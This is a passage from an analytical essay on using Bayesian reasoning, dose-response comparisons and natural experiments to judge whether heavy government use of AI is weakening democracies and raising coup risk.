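Suppose an analyst starts with a 10 percent probability of a break, then sees expert scores fall faster and a forecasting model predict far too few breakdowns. Each of these signs has a likelihood ratio of 3 in the table. If the signs are independent of each other whether or not a break has begun, their ratios multiply to 9. The odds of a break then rise from 1:9 to 1:1, a probability of 50 percent.

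But the forecasters may be checking their model against the same expert scores. If coders have become stricter, the scores will fall and the model will seem to miss breakdowns at the same time. Suppose that once the scores have fallen, the model misses 90 percent of the time with a break and 80 percent of the time without one. The chance of seeing both signs is then

0.60 × 0.90 = 0.54 with a break, and 0.20 × 0.80 = 0.16 without one.

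The combined ratio of 3.4 raises the probability of a break to 27 percent. The falling scores alone would have raised it to 25 percent, so the model's failure adds only two percentage points. The analyst who multiplied the ratios therefore counted mostly the same evidence twice.

Checking each sign separately would not reveal the mistake, because each still appears 60 percent of the time with a break and 20 percent without one. The analyst has to ask what could cause both signs at once. Treisman's model gives a reason to ask, because the total it predicted was far off only in V-Dem's data. Pairing a fall in V-Dem's scores with a check of military procurement records would provide more information, since a change in coders' standards can't affect the records.

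### Whether AI is responsible

Even strong evidence of a break would not show what caused it. Nord and colleagues trace the global decline in democracy back at least 25 years, which means much of it predates current AI systems. The coups since 2020 also have other plausible causes, including insurgencies and weaker international pressure. A rising hazard during an AI transition would therefore be weak evidence that AI caused the rise.

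A better test is to check for a dose-response relationship, in which the countries and institutions that use AI most heavily change first and most. Suppose countries are ranked by how much of their security and administrative work AI does. If AI has no effect and nothing else differs, the quarter of countries with the heaviest use should contain about a quarter of new democratic declines. If heavy use triples the hazard, that group should contain half. Finding five of ten new declines there would be 4.2 times as likely under a tripled hazard as under no effect.

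The ten newest declines in V-Dem's data don't settle whether a break has begun. Democracy Without Borders lists them as Cambodia, Croatia, Italy, Kuwait, Madagascar, Slovakia, Slovenia, Togo, the United Kingdom and the United States. The United Kingdom and the United States are centres of AI development, but developing AI is different from using it to govern. The V-Dem Institute notes that six of the ten are in Europe and North America. Governments there may use more AI because they are richer, so even if a ranking of countries by AI use matched the declines, the cause could be some other problem that rich democracies share.

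Comparing each country with its own past removes the effect of fixed differences between countries. Suppose the yearly hazard rises from 0.5 to 1.5 percent in countries that use AI heavily and from 2 to 2.5 percent in countries that use it lightly. The heavy users are still safer, but their hazard has risen by half a percentage point more. This extra rise is evidence of an effect only if the hazard would otherwise have changed by the same amount in both groups, which is more believable if their hazards moved together before AI arrived.

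Breakdowns are so rare that such estimates would take many years. Comparing institutions within a country could provide evidence sooner. If some police forces or ministries automate earlier than others, researchers could check whether refusals of illegal orders, leaks and successful legal challenges decline first in those institutions. Such a pattern would support the claim that AI weakens the restraints on leaders, but it would not show that weaker restraints have made a breakdown more likely.

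Heavy AI use could also be a response to danger, as coup-proofing seems to be. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith's use of leaders' health suggests a way to test this. They estimate that in a country at the middle of the coalition scale, a leader who will die of a chronic illness within five years faces a yearly coup risk about six percentage points higher. Since leaders don't choose when to fall ill, a rise in purchases of loyal AI after a diagnosis would be evidence that danger drives adoption. Evidence that AI use raises coup risk could come from governments that put more people back in control of automated forces for reasons unrelated to that risk, such as a court ruling. If their coup hazard then fell while it stayed high elsewhere, AI would be a much more likely cause.
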